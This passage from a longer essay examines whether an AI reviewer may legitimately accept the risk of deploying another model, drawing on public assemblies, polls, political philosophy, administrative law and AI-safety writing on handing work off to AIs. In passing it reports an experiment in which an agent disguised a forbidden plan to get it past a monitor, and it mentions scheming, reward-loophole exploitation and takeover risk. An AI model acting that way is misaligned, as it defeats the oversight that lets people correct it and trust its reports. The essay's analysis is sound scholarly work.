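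In the assembly with Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI to follow and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that finds patterns of agreement. According to Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, Anthropic combined overlapping statements and trained an experimental model on 75 principles. Participants supported giving priority to the needs of marginalised communities by 56 per cent to 25, but the final list left this out for lack of consensus.

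The assembly with OpenAI dealt more directly with risk. Over two weeks in June 2023, another 1,000 or so Americans submitted and ranked statements about what they wanted to make sure of when "making AI safe for the public". They gave high priority to sufficient regulation and to people understanding the systems, and ranked worries about overregulation last. The Collective Intelligence Project expected the results to inform OpenAI's tests and release criteria. OpenAI expressed support for public input but set out no specific steps in response.

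In both cases people could influence the list of concerns or principles, but they could not refuse a release, set a level of acceptable risk or require the company to act on their answers. Democracy Technologies adds that the Anthropic assembly screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI, and that the consultations took place online and focused on the United States. At the time it saw no direct effect on any AI available to the public. Ovadya and colleagues report a small effect since then, because Anthropic used one of the public's clauses in training a deployed model. They grade the exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1.

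### Whom people want to decide

People who want the public to consent might expect the public to want this too. The polls give them only partial support.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places; AI companies came fourth |
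| Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, for Fox News | 1,001 registered US voters, 12 to 15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%; about 10% wanted no regulation |
| Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) | 1,000 US adults, 13 to 18 May 2026 | How far they feel they "have a say in how artificial intelligence is developed and regulated" | Not at all 49%, not much 30%, somewhat 14%, very much 7% |

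The industry came fourth in one of the first two polls and narrowly first in the other, probably in large part because the polls offered different choices. The Fox News results list no scientific organisations, the most popular choice in the earlier poll, and they split government three ways. State governments and Congress together had 50 per cent. Bryson Gillette had also described advanced AI to its respondents beforehand, including critics' warning of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI.

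Verasight found that most Americans feel they have little say, which fits the complaint behind the consent view. But people who feel left out may not want a vote on each release. When people choose who should decide, many choose scientists and regulators. An advocate of consent could accept this as consent to delegation, just as a patient may tell a surgeon to use her own judgement. An agency could then decide for the public, provided the public can take that power back.

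None of these questions asked people whether they would accept a stated risk in return for a stated benefit. The respondents were also all Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people model B could kill.

### The case for institutions and experts

Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources, which leads to injustice. In his view, it is also morally short-sighted, creates problems of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the call. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

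His first two objections are weaker for model B than for most AI. A company may owe the public no special justification for choosing which songs to recommend, but it does owe one for exposing strangers to sudden death. A public decision on B's release also wouldn't duplicate an existing one, because no public body now has to approve such a release. The objection about resources is much harder to dismiss. People with two jobs and small children have less time to study safety cases than retired engineers do, so frequent consultations could give more influence to people who already have plenty of it. Paying participants and selecting them by lot reduce this problem, though these measures have drawbacks.

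Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight plausible arguments against democratising AI that, they say, rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks and warn only against rejecting it too early. That leaves room for Himmelreich's alternative, and the two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since Himmelreich himself says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how.

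In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare rule by the affected public with rule by experts, which they call "epistocratic". They discuss which values an AI should follow, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to the decision to release one.

One argument for requiring public consent is that the public makes better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 49 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that real voters meet the conditions, and note that the theorem could also support a panel of experts.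 The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. There is one for the finding, since B either does or does not have a risk near 1 in 10,000, but this is the question the public knows least about. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to whether people should run the risk.

The other argument is that people should not have to live under values that others force on them. Steingrüber and Baum think it succeeds only if its defenders can show four things:

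1. Developers can coerce people through an AI's alignment.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in another way.

They see problems with all four. On the first and last, they point out that an AI that refuses to buy meat for its user coerces nobody if the user can easily switch to another AI. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by making sure people can choose among several differently aligned systems. This reply fails for catastrophic risk, because someone who switches from model B to a rival is just as exposed to B as before, and adding more systems may increase the danger.

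Experts could also use a decision rule designed for moral disagreement, such as one that scores each option under several moral theories, weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be right, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose releasing B scores +10 under a theory with a 60 per cent weight and −20 under one with a 40 per cent weight, while refusing scores zero under both. The total for release is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so under this rule the experts should refuse. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, the total would be +1 and they should go ahead. Because the weights can change the decision, the people who set them would in effect be deciding for everyone else.

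A democratic process has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the voting method and the required majority before anyone can vote. People who reasonably reject those rules may also reject the result. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and favour combining them in at least some cases.

For model B, experts could estimate the risk and an assembly could decide whether to accept it. If the experts relied on model A for the figure of 1 in 10,000, the assembly would also have to decide how far to trust A.

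## The view that no AI system may accept the risk

An assembly that trusted model A's figure would still make the decision itself. On a stricter view, people may consult an AI but may never let it accept a risk on their behalf, however accurate it is. Five arguments support this view, one of them drawn from an Australian court case. The philosophers who discuss this mostly write about courts, welfare offices and online platforms, and few would support a complete ban.

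### Grounds that citizens can know

The argument from publicity runs as follows:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that citizens can find out and assess.
2. Machine-learned decisions do not rest on such reasons.
3. Therefore, a machine-learned decision to accept a public risk is not legitimate.

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari defend an argument of this kind. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026), they argue that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if those in power cannot connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. Even an accurate decision can fail this test. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin acts wrongly even if the defendant is guilty. The police may not fine a driver just because people with similar cars often speed, but have to measure her own speed. Machine-learning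 systems typically work from patterns in past cases, and even their makers may be unable to trace how billions of learned numbers produced one answer.

The objection to statistical reasons is weaker for model B, because a decision about risk is a decision about probabilities, whereas a court has to establish what one defendant did. The objection about access is just as strong, because if nobody can explain how A got from the evidence to 1 in 10,000, the public can't tell a careful estimate from a lucky guess.

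In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) explains why access matters. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. Those who use it need a good purpose, a proper procedure and the right to use it. In his view that right comes from democratic authorization, which people cannot give or withdraw if they don't know how power is being used. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter cannot show that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. He therefore argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not only to the individuals they affect.

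Lazar applies his strictest demands to governing power, which is the power to set and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Releasing one product is arguably not governing, but deciding how much catastrophic risk the public must tolerate is much closer to it.

#### Explaining the system instead of each output

Lazar's theory leaves more room for AI than the second premise suggests. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish that those in power are acting legitimately, but she doesn't need to understand every detail of how the system works. She needs to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether a small change in the evidence would reverse the result, and who set the system up and by what authority.

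Abiri suggests similar substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each output: stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. He uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, so his substitutes might lead people to accept power without making it rightful. He also warns that a company's own procedures, however polished, cannot provide public authorization.

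Another version of this reply is that citizens could examine the case for introducing an opaque system even if they could not follow its individual decisions. Appeals would then have to go to a body that did not use such a system, or the appeal decisions would be opaque too.

*Transparency As Design Publicity* goes further and argues that if a model consistently pursues a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. That is plausible for thousands of small loans, because a lender can count the mistakes and compare them with the benefits. It is much harder to accept for model B, because one wrong prediction could kill 10,000 people and there is no long series of similar releases whose benefits could be weighed against those deaths.

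Under the publicity argument, advisory approval is therefore acceptable as long as the humans who decide publish their own reasons and don't just repeat A's verdict. Default approval is unacceptable when B is deployed because a deadline passed and nobody gave reasons. Final approval is unacceptable if the public gets only a verdict. It might be acceptable if people could examine the rules, evidence and tests behind the verdict, and if A's written reasons were the ones that actually produced it, which is an empirical question.

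Human brains are opaque too, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar replies that citizens don't need access to an official's private motives. An institution can report the procedure it followed, the evidence it used, the reasons its members gave and whether it treated like cases alike. He thinks algorithmic systems could meet the same demand. By this standard, a committee of professors that met in private and published only the word "approved" would fail just as A would.

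### A part for people to play

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), is less worried about secrecy than about systems that people could not follow even with full access. An algocracy, in his sense, is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. It doesn't require machines to seize power. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
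2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to any free shelf, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know that this saves space, but they can no longer find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public institutions could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

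He thinks citizens must know more than a system's general purpose. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors that make it work, though not in extremely fine detail. A public that knew only that model A was good at spotting dangerous methods would be in the same position as the warehouse workers.

Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones. A human "in the loop" must give the command, a human "on the loop" can override the machine, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. These positions correspond closely to advisory, default and final approval. Danaher thinks keeping a human in or on the loop is not enough, because someone who can't understand a recommendation will struggle to question it.

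Experts might understand it, but citizens and courts would then depend on the experts, and rule by an intellectual elite would replace rule by algorithm. Giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the other AIs might not help either. Danaher points to chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where a top player can be a handicap because she overrules the computer too often. If people get the best results by deferring to their assistants, the assistants may reduce their role.

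#### A cost or a veto

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures, and he does not conclude that governments should reject these systems. He lists benefits, such as catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. A carefully designed system might also be less biased than the officials it replaces. He would weigh these gains against the loss of participation. If A could prevent disasters that people would miss, its opacity would still be a serious drawback under his argument, but the argument would not prove that A may never decide.

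Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies more directly. He argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because opaque government goes on to violate the public's rights and its own obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers, he argues, do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense. He concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that their critics need new grounds for objecting.

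If Volkov is right, model A might not wrong anyone by being impossible to understand. But a minister who hands the decision to A still has duties to the public, and she may breach them by choosing a decider that nobody can question. The objection would then apply to appointing A rather than to A's conduct.

The participation argument counts even against advisory approval if the officials who receive the advice can't assess it. It counts more heavily against default approval, where officials may not review the decision at all, and most heavily against final approval. People could still take part at other points, for instance by setting the limits within which A works. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* concludes that handing "certain forms of decision-making" to AI would harm legitimacy, but doesn't extend this to every form. Deciding how much danger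 other people must live with is plausibly one of the forms that would.

Expert committees also do poorly by this standard. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that standards bodies and professional groups settle political questions among people with similar qualifications, which leaves out the views and experience of many others. Danaher accepts that governments already rely on such experts, but considers this a compromise that people should escape if they can.

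A human committee does have one advantage, which is that its members can resist a decision from within. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) says that officials in human institutions oppose one another because their incentives and judgements differ, and that a liberal state depends on this resistance. On a committee of five, one member can write a dissent, resign or alert a journalist. Five copies of model A with the same training and instructions would provide much less resistance.

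### Someone to answer for the decision

If model B kills 10,000 people, the survivors will want to know who is to blame. That gives rise to a third argument:

1. Whoever accepts a risk on behalf of others must be open to dismissal, lawsuits or punishment if the decision was wrong.
2. Nobody can do any of these things to an AI in a way that makes it answerable.
3. Therefore, no AI may accept a risk on behalf of others.

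Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives two reasons for holding people and organisations accountable. Accountability gives them an incentive to do better, and it means there is "an agent to pin injustices on" when something goes wrong. Without such an agent, he suggests, people cannot tell blameworthy mistakes from bad luck. He concludes that individual accountability is essential but not enough, partly because a system's overall effect can be harmful even when no single decision-maker is at fault.

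One reply is that companies are not human either. A company can't be imprisoned or feel shame, but it has legal duties, owns property and can lose a lawsuit. California is suing OpenAI itself, and the case doesn't depend on showing that a particular engineer was at fault. A legislature could give model A a similar legal status, with a fund or an insurance policy to compensate the people it harms.

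This shows that an agent can hold duties without being a person, so the argument cannot rest on the fact that A is not human. But a fine changes a company's behaviour because the owners lose money and the managers may lose their jobs. A fine on A might not cost anyone anything. If the developer supplied the money, the developer would be answering for the decision instead of A. A fund would also have to be very large, since a catastrophe of this size could produce claims of $100 billion.

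Lazar requires that people be able to replace those in power who fail to meet their expectations. An agency might find it easier to withdraw A than to remove a stubborn chief executive, but it is less clear what would count as replacing A. If the developer retrained A for a week and gave it a new version number, the public could reasonably doubt that it had been replaced.

#### The people behind the AI

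A better reply is that although nobody can punish A, the people who gave it the decision can be held responsible. A hospital cannot avoid blame by saying its scanner made the mistake, and an agency that delegated to A would likewise remain answerable for choosing, supervising and continuing to use it. Lazar wants a record that traces each decision through the people involved, back to the public that authorized them. *Beyond transparency*, which is about governments' use of algorithms, also proposes explanations that help the public assign responsibility.

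This works only if the people in the record could have changed the result. An official who has to sign whatever A decides is a scapegoat. Final approval is therefore the worst arrangement for holding people responsible, though the legislature that created it would still answer to voters. Under default approval, it is fair to blame an official who had enough time and evidence to stop B and didn't, but much less fair if she had ten minutes and a summary that A wrote. Advisory approval raises no special difficulty because a person makes the decision.

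Many human decision-makers are hard to punish too. Each member of a committee can blame the others. American federal judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. People accept this partly because judges publish their reasons and higher courts can reverse them. The first premise is therefore too strict if it requires personal punishment. A more plausible premise is that someone must be able to correct the decision and answer for the arrangement. This weaker premise would allow an AI to accept the risk in some cases.

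### Whether an AI output is a decision at all

An Australian tax dispute suggests a fourth argument, that perhaps nobody has accepted a risk unless a person has made up their mind to accept it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid. The office then asked for more interest and said it had never decided to waive it. A computer had generated the letter from details an official entered into a template.

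The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter looked like the outward act, but no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

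Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to change as computers took over part or all of the work of deciding. In his view, whether a decision had been made should depend on the circumstances, including what the authority had outwardly done. He also worried that an authority could otherwise disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision.

Suppose a statute gave a human official the power to license model B, and A issued the licence without her. Under the majority's test there would probably be no licence, because nobody with the power to grant one had reached a conclusion. This supports the view that an AI cannot accept the risk, but it might also leave people harmed by B with no decision for a court to set aside, just as the taxpayer lost because the letter did not count as a decision. Kerr's approach would make it easier to hold the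 agency to what its system had done.

The case is a limited precedent for AI. It concerned one statutory power and a simple template, and a legislature can pass a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. The majority also did not hold that machines must never decide anything.

Its test permits advisory approval, because a person considers A's advice and reaches a conclusion. Default approval is doubtful if the official never opens the file, though a statute might make the licence take effect automatically at the deadline. Final approval fails unless the law treats A's output as a decision. The test doesn't favour humans as such. A human committee that signed a batch of licences without considering them would have trouble showing that it had decided anything. If it did deliberate, it would pass even if it never explained its reasons.

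### A reviewer that needs reviewing

The last argument concerns how developers made the reviewer AI:

1. Model A's approval of an alignment method is good evidence only if A is itself well aligned.
2. Developers aligned A by methods that nobody has yet shown to be sound.
3. Therefore, A's approval presupposes part of what it is supposed to establish.

The problem is worst when A and B went through the same method. Suppose people initially think the method is 80 per cent likely to be sound, and that A always approves a sound method. If the method is unsound, A has the same flaw as B and wrongly approves 90 per cent of the time. After A's approval, the chance that the method is sound is

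0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82,

or 82 per cent, hardly more than before. With an independent reviewer that wrongly approves only 10 per cent of unsound methods, it would be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98 per cent.

The approval is therefore weak but not worthless evidence. Every check depends on something that nobody has fully checked, and people also have to use their own reasoning to judge whether they reason well. They avoid a vicious circle by comparing sources whose errors have different causes and by testing predictions against events. Developers could apply some of these checks to A by hiding known faults in test models, asking human researchers to repeat part of its work, and using reviewers from other companies.

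Lazar thinks people can reasonably tolerate a method they don't understand under some conditions. Many patients would choose a drug that doctors can't explain over a less effective one that they can. He thinks this is reasonable because trials can measure the drug's effects, and because patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Model A's figure has much less support. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the annual risk was below 1 in 10,000, people would need about 30,000 years of running systems like B without a catastrophe. If the developer supplies A, the developer's interests also differ from the public's.

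#### Reliability or legitimacy

On its own, circularity is an objection to A's reliability. If researchers later proved by independent means that A's alignment was sound, the objection would disappear, but A would not have gained any right to decide.

It becomes an objection to legitimacy if A's right to decide is supposed to rest on its accuracy, as some instrumental theories of authority would allow, because A could not establish that right by vouching for itself. It is also an objection to legitimacy if A's verdict on the method determines whether A may go on approving methods, since A would then be judging its own case. Courts disqualify a judge with a personal stake even if she is likely to rule correctly, because the parties should not have to depend on her resisting temptation.

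Circularity weakens A's evidence whether A's approval is advisory, the default or final. An adviser with a known blind spot can still be useful if the humans discount its advice and look for evidence elsewhere. Default approval is riskier because A's error stands unless someone notices it, and final approval prevents people from acting on independent evidence even when they have it. A committee of the method's inventors would have a similar conflict of interest, but outside experts would not, however secretive they were, because the method had not shaped their motives. The experts would lose much of that advantage if the only analysis they read was written by A.

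## The view that an AI system may accept the risk if the public authorizes it

Most objections to letting an AI accept the risk allow exceptions, and a defender of the idea can build on them. On this view, model A may accept the risk of deploying model B if a legislature, and not just the developer, gives it that power within limits, and if people can examine and overturn its decisions.

On this view, the three tests of public authorization, contestability and reason-giving concern the relation between a decider and the people affected, whatever the decider is made of. A human chief executive can fail all three. If a statute authorizes A, its reasons are published and a court can review its decisions, anyone who thinks A must still fail needs a further premise about machines.

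### Why a more reliable decider might have authority

This view can start from Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz calls this the service conception, because an authority exists to serve the people it directs. Its directives should reflect those people's reasons and replace their own judgement on the matter, rather than just count as one more thing to consider.

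An invented example shows the reason for that last requirement, which may sound extreme. Suppose an agency reviews 100 alignment methods, 10 of which are unsound. On their own, its officials would approve four of the unsound methods, while model A would approve only one. If the officials treat A's verdicts as advice and overrule a third of its nine correct rejections, they approve three more unsound methods. That brings the total back to four, so the agency is no safer than it would have been without A.

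This reasoning allows the authority to be non-human, but only if there is good evidence, from a source other than A, that A is more reliable than the officials.

Raz's theory also justifies less authority for A than it first appears to. An authority issues directives, and A's verdict directs the agency, not the strangers whom B might kill. If the agency has a duty not to endanger people needlessly, and would fulfil that duty better by obeying A, then A may have authority over the agency. It doesn't follow that A has a right to expose the strangers to the risk. Raz also makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Someone could argue that a society's tolerance for catastrophe is such a matter, in which case A's accuracy wouldn't justify letting A decide.

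Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz conflates expertise with authority applies here too. Star and Delmas explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Darwall wants to replace Raz's account with a "second-personal" one, which ties authority to the standing to make demands of someone and hold them accountable. Star and Delmas think both accounts assume too much, and that practical authority is fundamentally authority over action rather than belief.

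Richard Arneson applies a similar idea to political power as a whole. *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (Arneson 2003) holds that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Arneson denies that people have a basic right to a democratic say. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a draft handout on his position, defines such a right as a natural right to an equal say in making the laws and choosing top officials, which people would have whether or not it was useful. For Arneson, a vote is a small share of power over other people, and such power has to be justified by what it does for those people. Arneson (2019) discusses situations that he thinks morally require something other than democracy.

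An instrumentalist would not object in principle to letting A license new models if that system prevented more disasters than an agency of officials, at no greater cost. But Arneson compares ways of governing as they operate over time, so a single accurate verdict from A gives little reason to prefer it. A fair comparison would include the company that supplies A, the officials who gradually stop checking its work, and the chance that someone tampers with A.

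It would also include the pressure that voters put on whoever decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that John Stuart Mill thought democracy made better laws partly because it forces decision-makers to consider the interests and opinions of most people. Model A doesn't depend on votes. It will take people's interests into account if its training has made it do so, or if elected politicians can replace it when it doesn't. An instrumentalist therefore has practical reasons to keep A under elected control, even without believing in a right to vote.

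### The missing equal say

Many philosophers think that instrumental theories leave out what is most important about democracy. Beckman (2021) notes in *Democracy* that its value may be instrumental, non-instrumental or both, and that one supposed source of non-instrumental value is the fairness of majority rule. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking for cheaper medicine. Giving each of them an equal say treats them as equals, which a wise decision made without them does not do, even if it gives them a better result.

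Authorization by a legislature is meant to answer this objection. Citizens use their equal say when they elect the lawmakers who give A its power and can take it back. They have no more say than that over most agency decisions, such as drug approvals. A critic who accepts this arrangement for drug regulators has to explain why it is unacceptable for A.

One explanation is that an official is a fellow citizen who has a single vote and lives under the same danger as everyone else, while A has no such stake. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on what people find objectionable about unequal power. If they object to being another person's inferior, A might be less of a superior than a senior official is, as long as nobody is ruling through it. A developer that trained A and could quietly alter it might be ruling through it, so the objection is then mostly about who controls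 A.

Instrumental theories pose a problem for this view because they treat authorization only as a means to good decisions. If A really produced the best results, its power would be legitimate on Arneson's theory even if nobody had voted for it. Theories of equal say do require the vote, but they give no reason to choose a machine. The authorization view needs both the public's right to choose who decides and A's reliability as a reason to choose A. Patients choose surgeons in much the same way. The combination is coherent, but neither Raz's theory nor Arneson's provides both parts. Like any national licensing system, public authorization also leaves out people who have no vote in the country concerned.

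### What American agencies may delegate

American law allows Congress to delegate decisions to an agency if the statute gives an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that agencies can use machine-learning algorithms within the powers they have. They liken an algorithm to the measuring instruments that agencies already rely on, with officials still deciding its goal and answering for its use.

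They also think that algorithms avoid a common worry about delegation, that private parties will use public power for their own ends. The algorithms they discuss pursue a mathematically stated objective, so officials have to say what they want more exactly than they would when instructing staff. Their argument covers both deciding individual cases and making general rules. A shorter essay from the same year, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, concludes that government uses of AI fit well within existing legal frameworks, but cautions that officials should keep ways to engage empathically with the public, because a machine can't provide empathy.

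Four years later, Coglianese (2021) suggested in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms might be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" because of their mathematical properties. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point out that public administration already suffers from well-documented errors and biases in individual judgement and group decisions. The fair comparison for automation is therefore with officials as they are. They still say the legality of automation depends on responsible choices about when and how to use it.

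This argument is strongest for a system that predicts one defined quantity, such as the chance that a factory is breaking pollution rules. Model A, by contrast, contains no formula that states the legislature's goal. It would read the statute as text and respond according to its training. That response might not serve the legislature's purpose, so the alignment problem would remain. Officials also couldn't assume that A would pursue only their ends. In eight attempts in Anthropic's August experiment, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a monitor.

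A separate legal doubt arises if the agency rents A from a developer. American courts generally presume that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outside bodies unless Congress allows it. A court might see a rented A as more like an outside contractor than a measuring instrument. A statute that expressly allowed the arrangement would remove most of this doubt, so this is another reason the view depends on legislation.

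### Laws that already let machines decide

Some legislatures have passed such laws for smaller decisions.

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, which corresponds roughly to acceptance. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague condition is met, which corresponds roughly to the less mechanical kind of finding. A licence for model B would probably involve both, so section 35a wouldn't allow it to be issued automatically. The German parliament could pass a special law allowing automated AI licences, subject to the constitution.

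German law also lets an authority that uses automatic systems leave out its reasons where the circumstances don't call for them, though the authority must consider relevant facts that a person raises and the system would miss. Omitting reasons may be sensible for a routine notice, but it would not satisfy the duty to give reasons for accepting a risk of mass death.

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions under specified parts of migration law. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's own. Unlike the German provision, the section doesn't exclude discretionary decisions. For the decisions it covers, it also removes the difficulty in *Pintarich*, where no official had reached a conclusion.

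A companion provision, section 495B, lets the minister replace a decision if the program was not working correctly and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. This makes sense when the applicant is the person the error would harm. For model B, the applicant would be the developer, and the people in danger would be third parties. If a licensing law copied the provision, officials could use it to correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken licence.

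Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorizes the decision. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

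The article comes closest to the authorization view in structure, because it restricts automated decisions by default and lets a legislature lift that restriction under certain conditions. However, it protects individuals from decisions made about them using their personal data. Releasing model B is a decision about a product, so the article would probably give no rights to the people B might kill.

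In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The company that calculated the score had treated the lender as the decision-maker. By the same reasoning, an agency could not make A a mere adviser just by calling it one.

None of these laws treats the machine as the holder of the power. A decision made under them, such as one about a visa or a loan, usually affects one person or household, and an authority that makes thousands of such decisions can discover its errors and correct many of them. The laws show that a legislature can write this kind of authorization, but they are weak evidence that one would be safe for catastrophic risk.

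### What researchers say about deferring to AI

AI safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting machines to take over some decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AI companies fear humanity will be "left in the dust" unless AI does the safety work. Jan Leike hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. These claims are about speed and skill, as is most of the literature on deference.

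Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates automating the research from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring its safety or quality. An AI could match the best human researchers while people still supervised it. For example, they might let the work proceed and step in only when they saw a problem, which would be default approval. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work, which they can check only by thinking it through. He leaves hand-off for a later essay and discusses here whether automation is safe, not who may authorize it.

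Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a much broader form of deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle outside dangers and make strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, and must be competent and well-intentioned on tasks that people can't check. The post recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme without being caught. The first systems could then improve their own alignment and judgement before handing over to better ones.

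The post judges when to defer by comparing deference with the alternatives. It says that deferring even to AIs that were probably scheming could make sense if time were short enough. It tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent if the first AIs are good enough and have a modest lead over rival projects. Even a 5 per cent chance of failure would be 500 times the annual risk from model B. The post doesn't discuss who would be entitled to accept a risk of that size for everyone else.

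Redwood Research wants the AIs to remain under the orders of "some group of humans" or a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government, but declines to discuss which. It also worries about company leaders with a reckless attitude to risk, who might prefer a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent chance of an AI takeover, to a 20 per cent chance of building it with no risk. Redwood Research treats this attitude as a political obstacle to deferring to AIs well. On the authorization view, it is also a reason those leaders should not be the ones to authorize the risk.

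*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) questions a proposal to build agents that do experimental alignment work and to confirm that they aren't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Under this definition, an agent that isn't scheming can still misbehave in isolated ways, such as by exploiting loopholes in a reward. It could therefore pass the check and still produce misleading results, which matters to any legislature that plans to treat the check as a qualification.

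Legitimacy usually comes up only in passing in these discussions. *Handoff*, a reference entry last edited in August 2026, describes a handoff as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power or both. Its standard example is a company handing control to its own AIs, including decisions about deploying their successors. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists legitimacy among the reasons why AIs should act minimally after a handoff. In a Redwood Research conversation, Greenblatt remarked that humans under broadly democratic control could decide to defer to AI successors. This is the authorization view, but he mentioned it only as a possibility while discussing something else.

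*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is the fullest treatment. It argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and revise their values. The conditions include strong evidence of alignment, success with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company, and a period in which humans make the major decisions in consultation with AI. The essay answers the worry that this would disenfranchise people by suggesting that democratic participation may be valuable only as a means to other ends. It argues that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on which treatments to develop.

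The cancer example applies well to findings, since a vote can't establish whether a drug shrinks tumours. It applies less well to accepting risk, because even the best oncologist needs the patient's agreement before starting treatment. Bentham's Bulldog also compares handing power to AIs with electing representatives. Voters can remove representatives, so the comparison supports a reversible handoff much better than an irreversible one. The essay suggests another democratic route, in which AIs get political rights and come to make most decisions as voters. This route depends on whether AIs have interests that deserve a vote, and it would change who counts as the public instead of getting the existing public's permission.

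### An illustrative scheme

Suppose a legislature wanted to authorize model A properly. The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers, and no country has adopted it.

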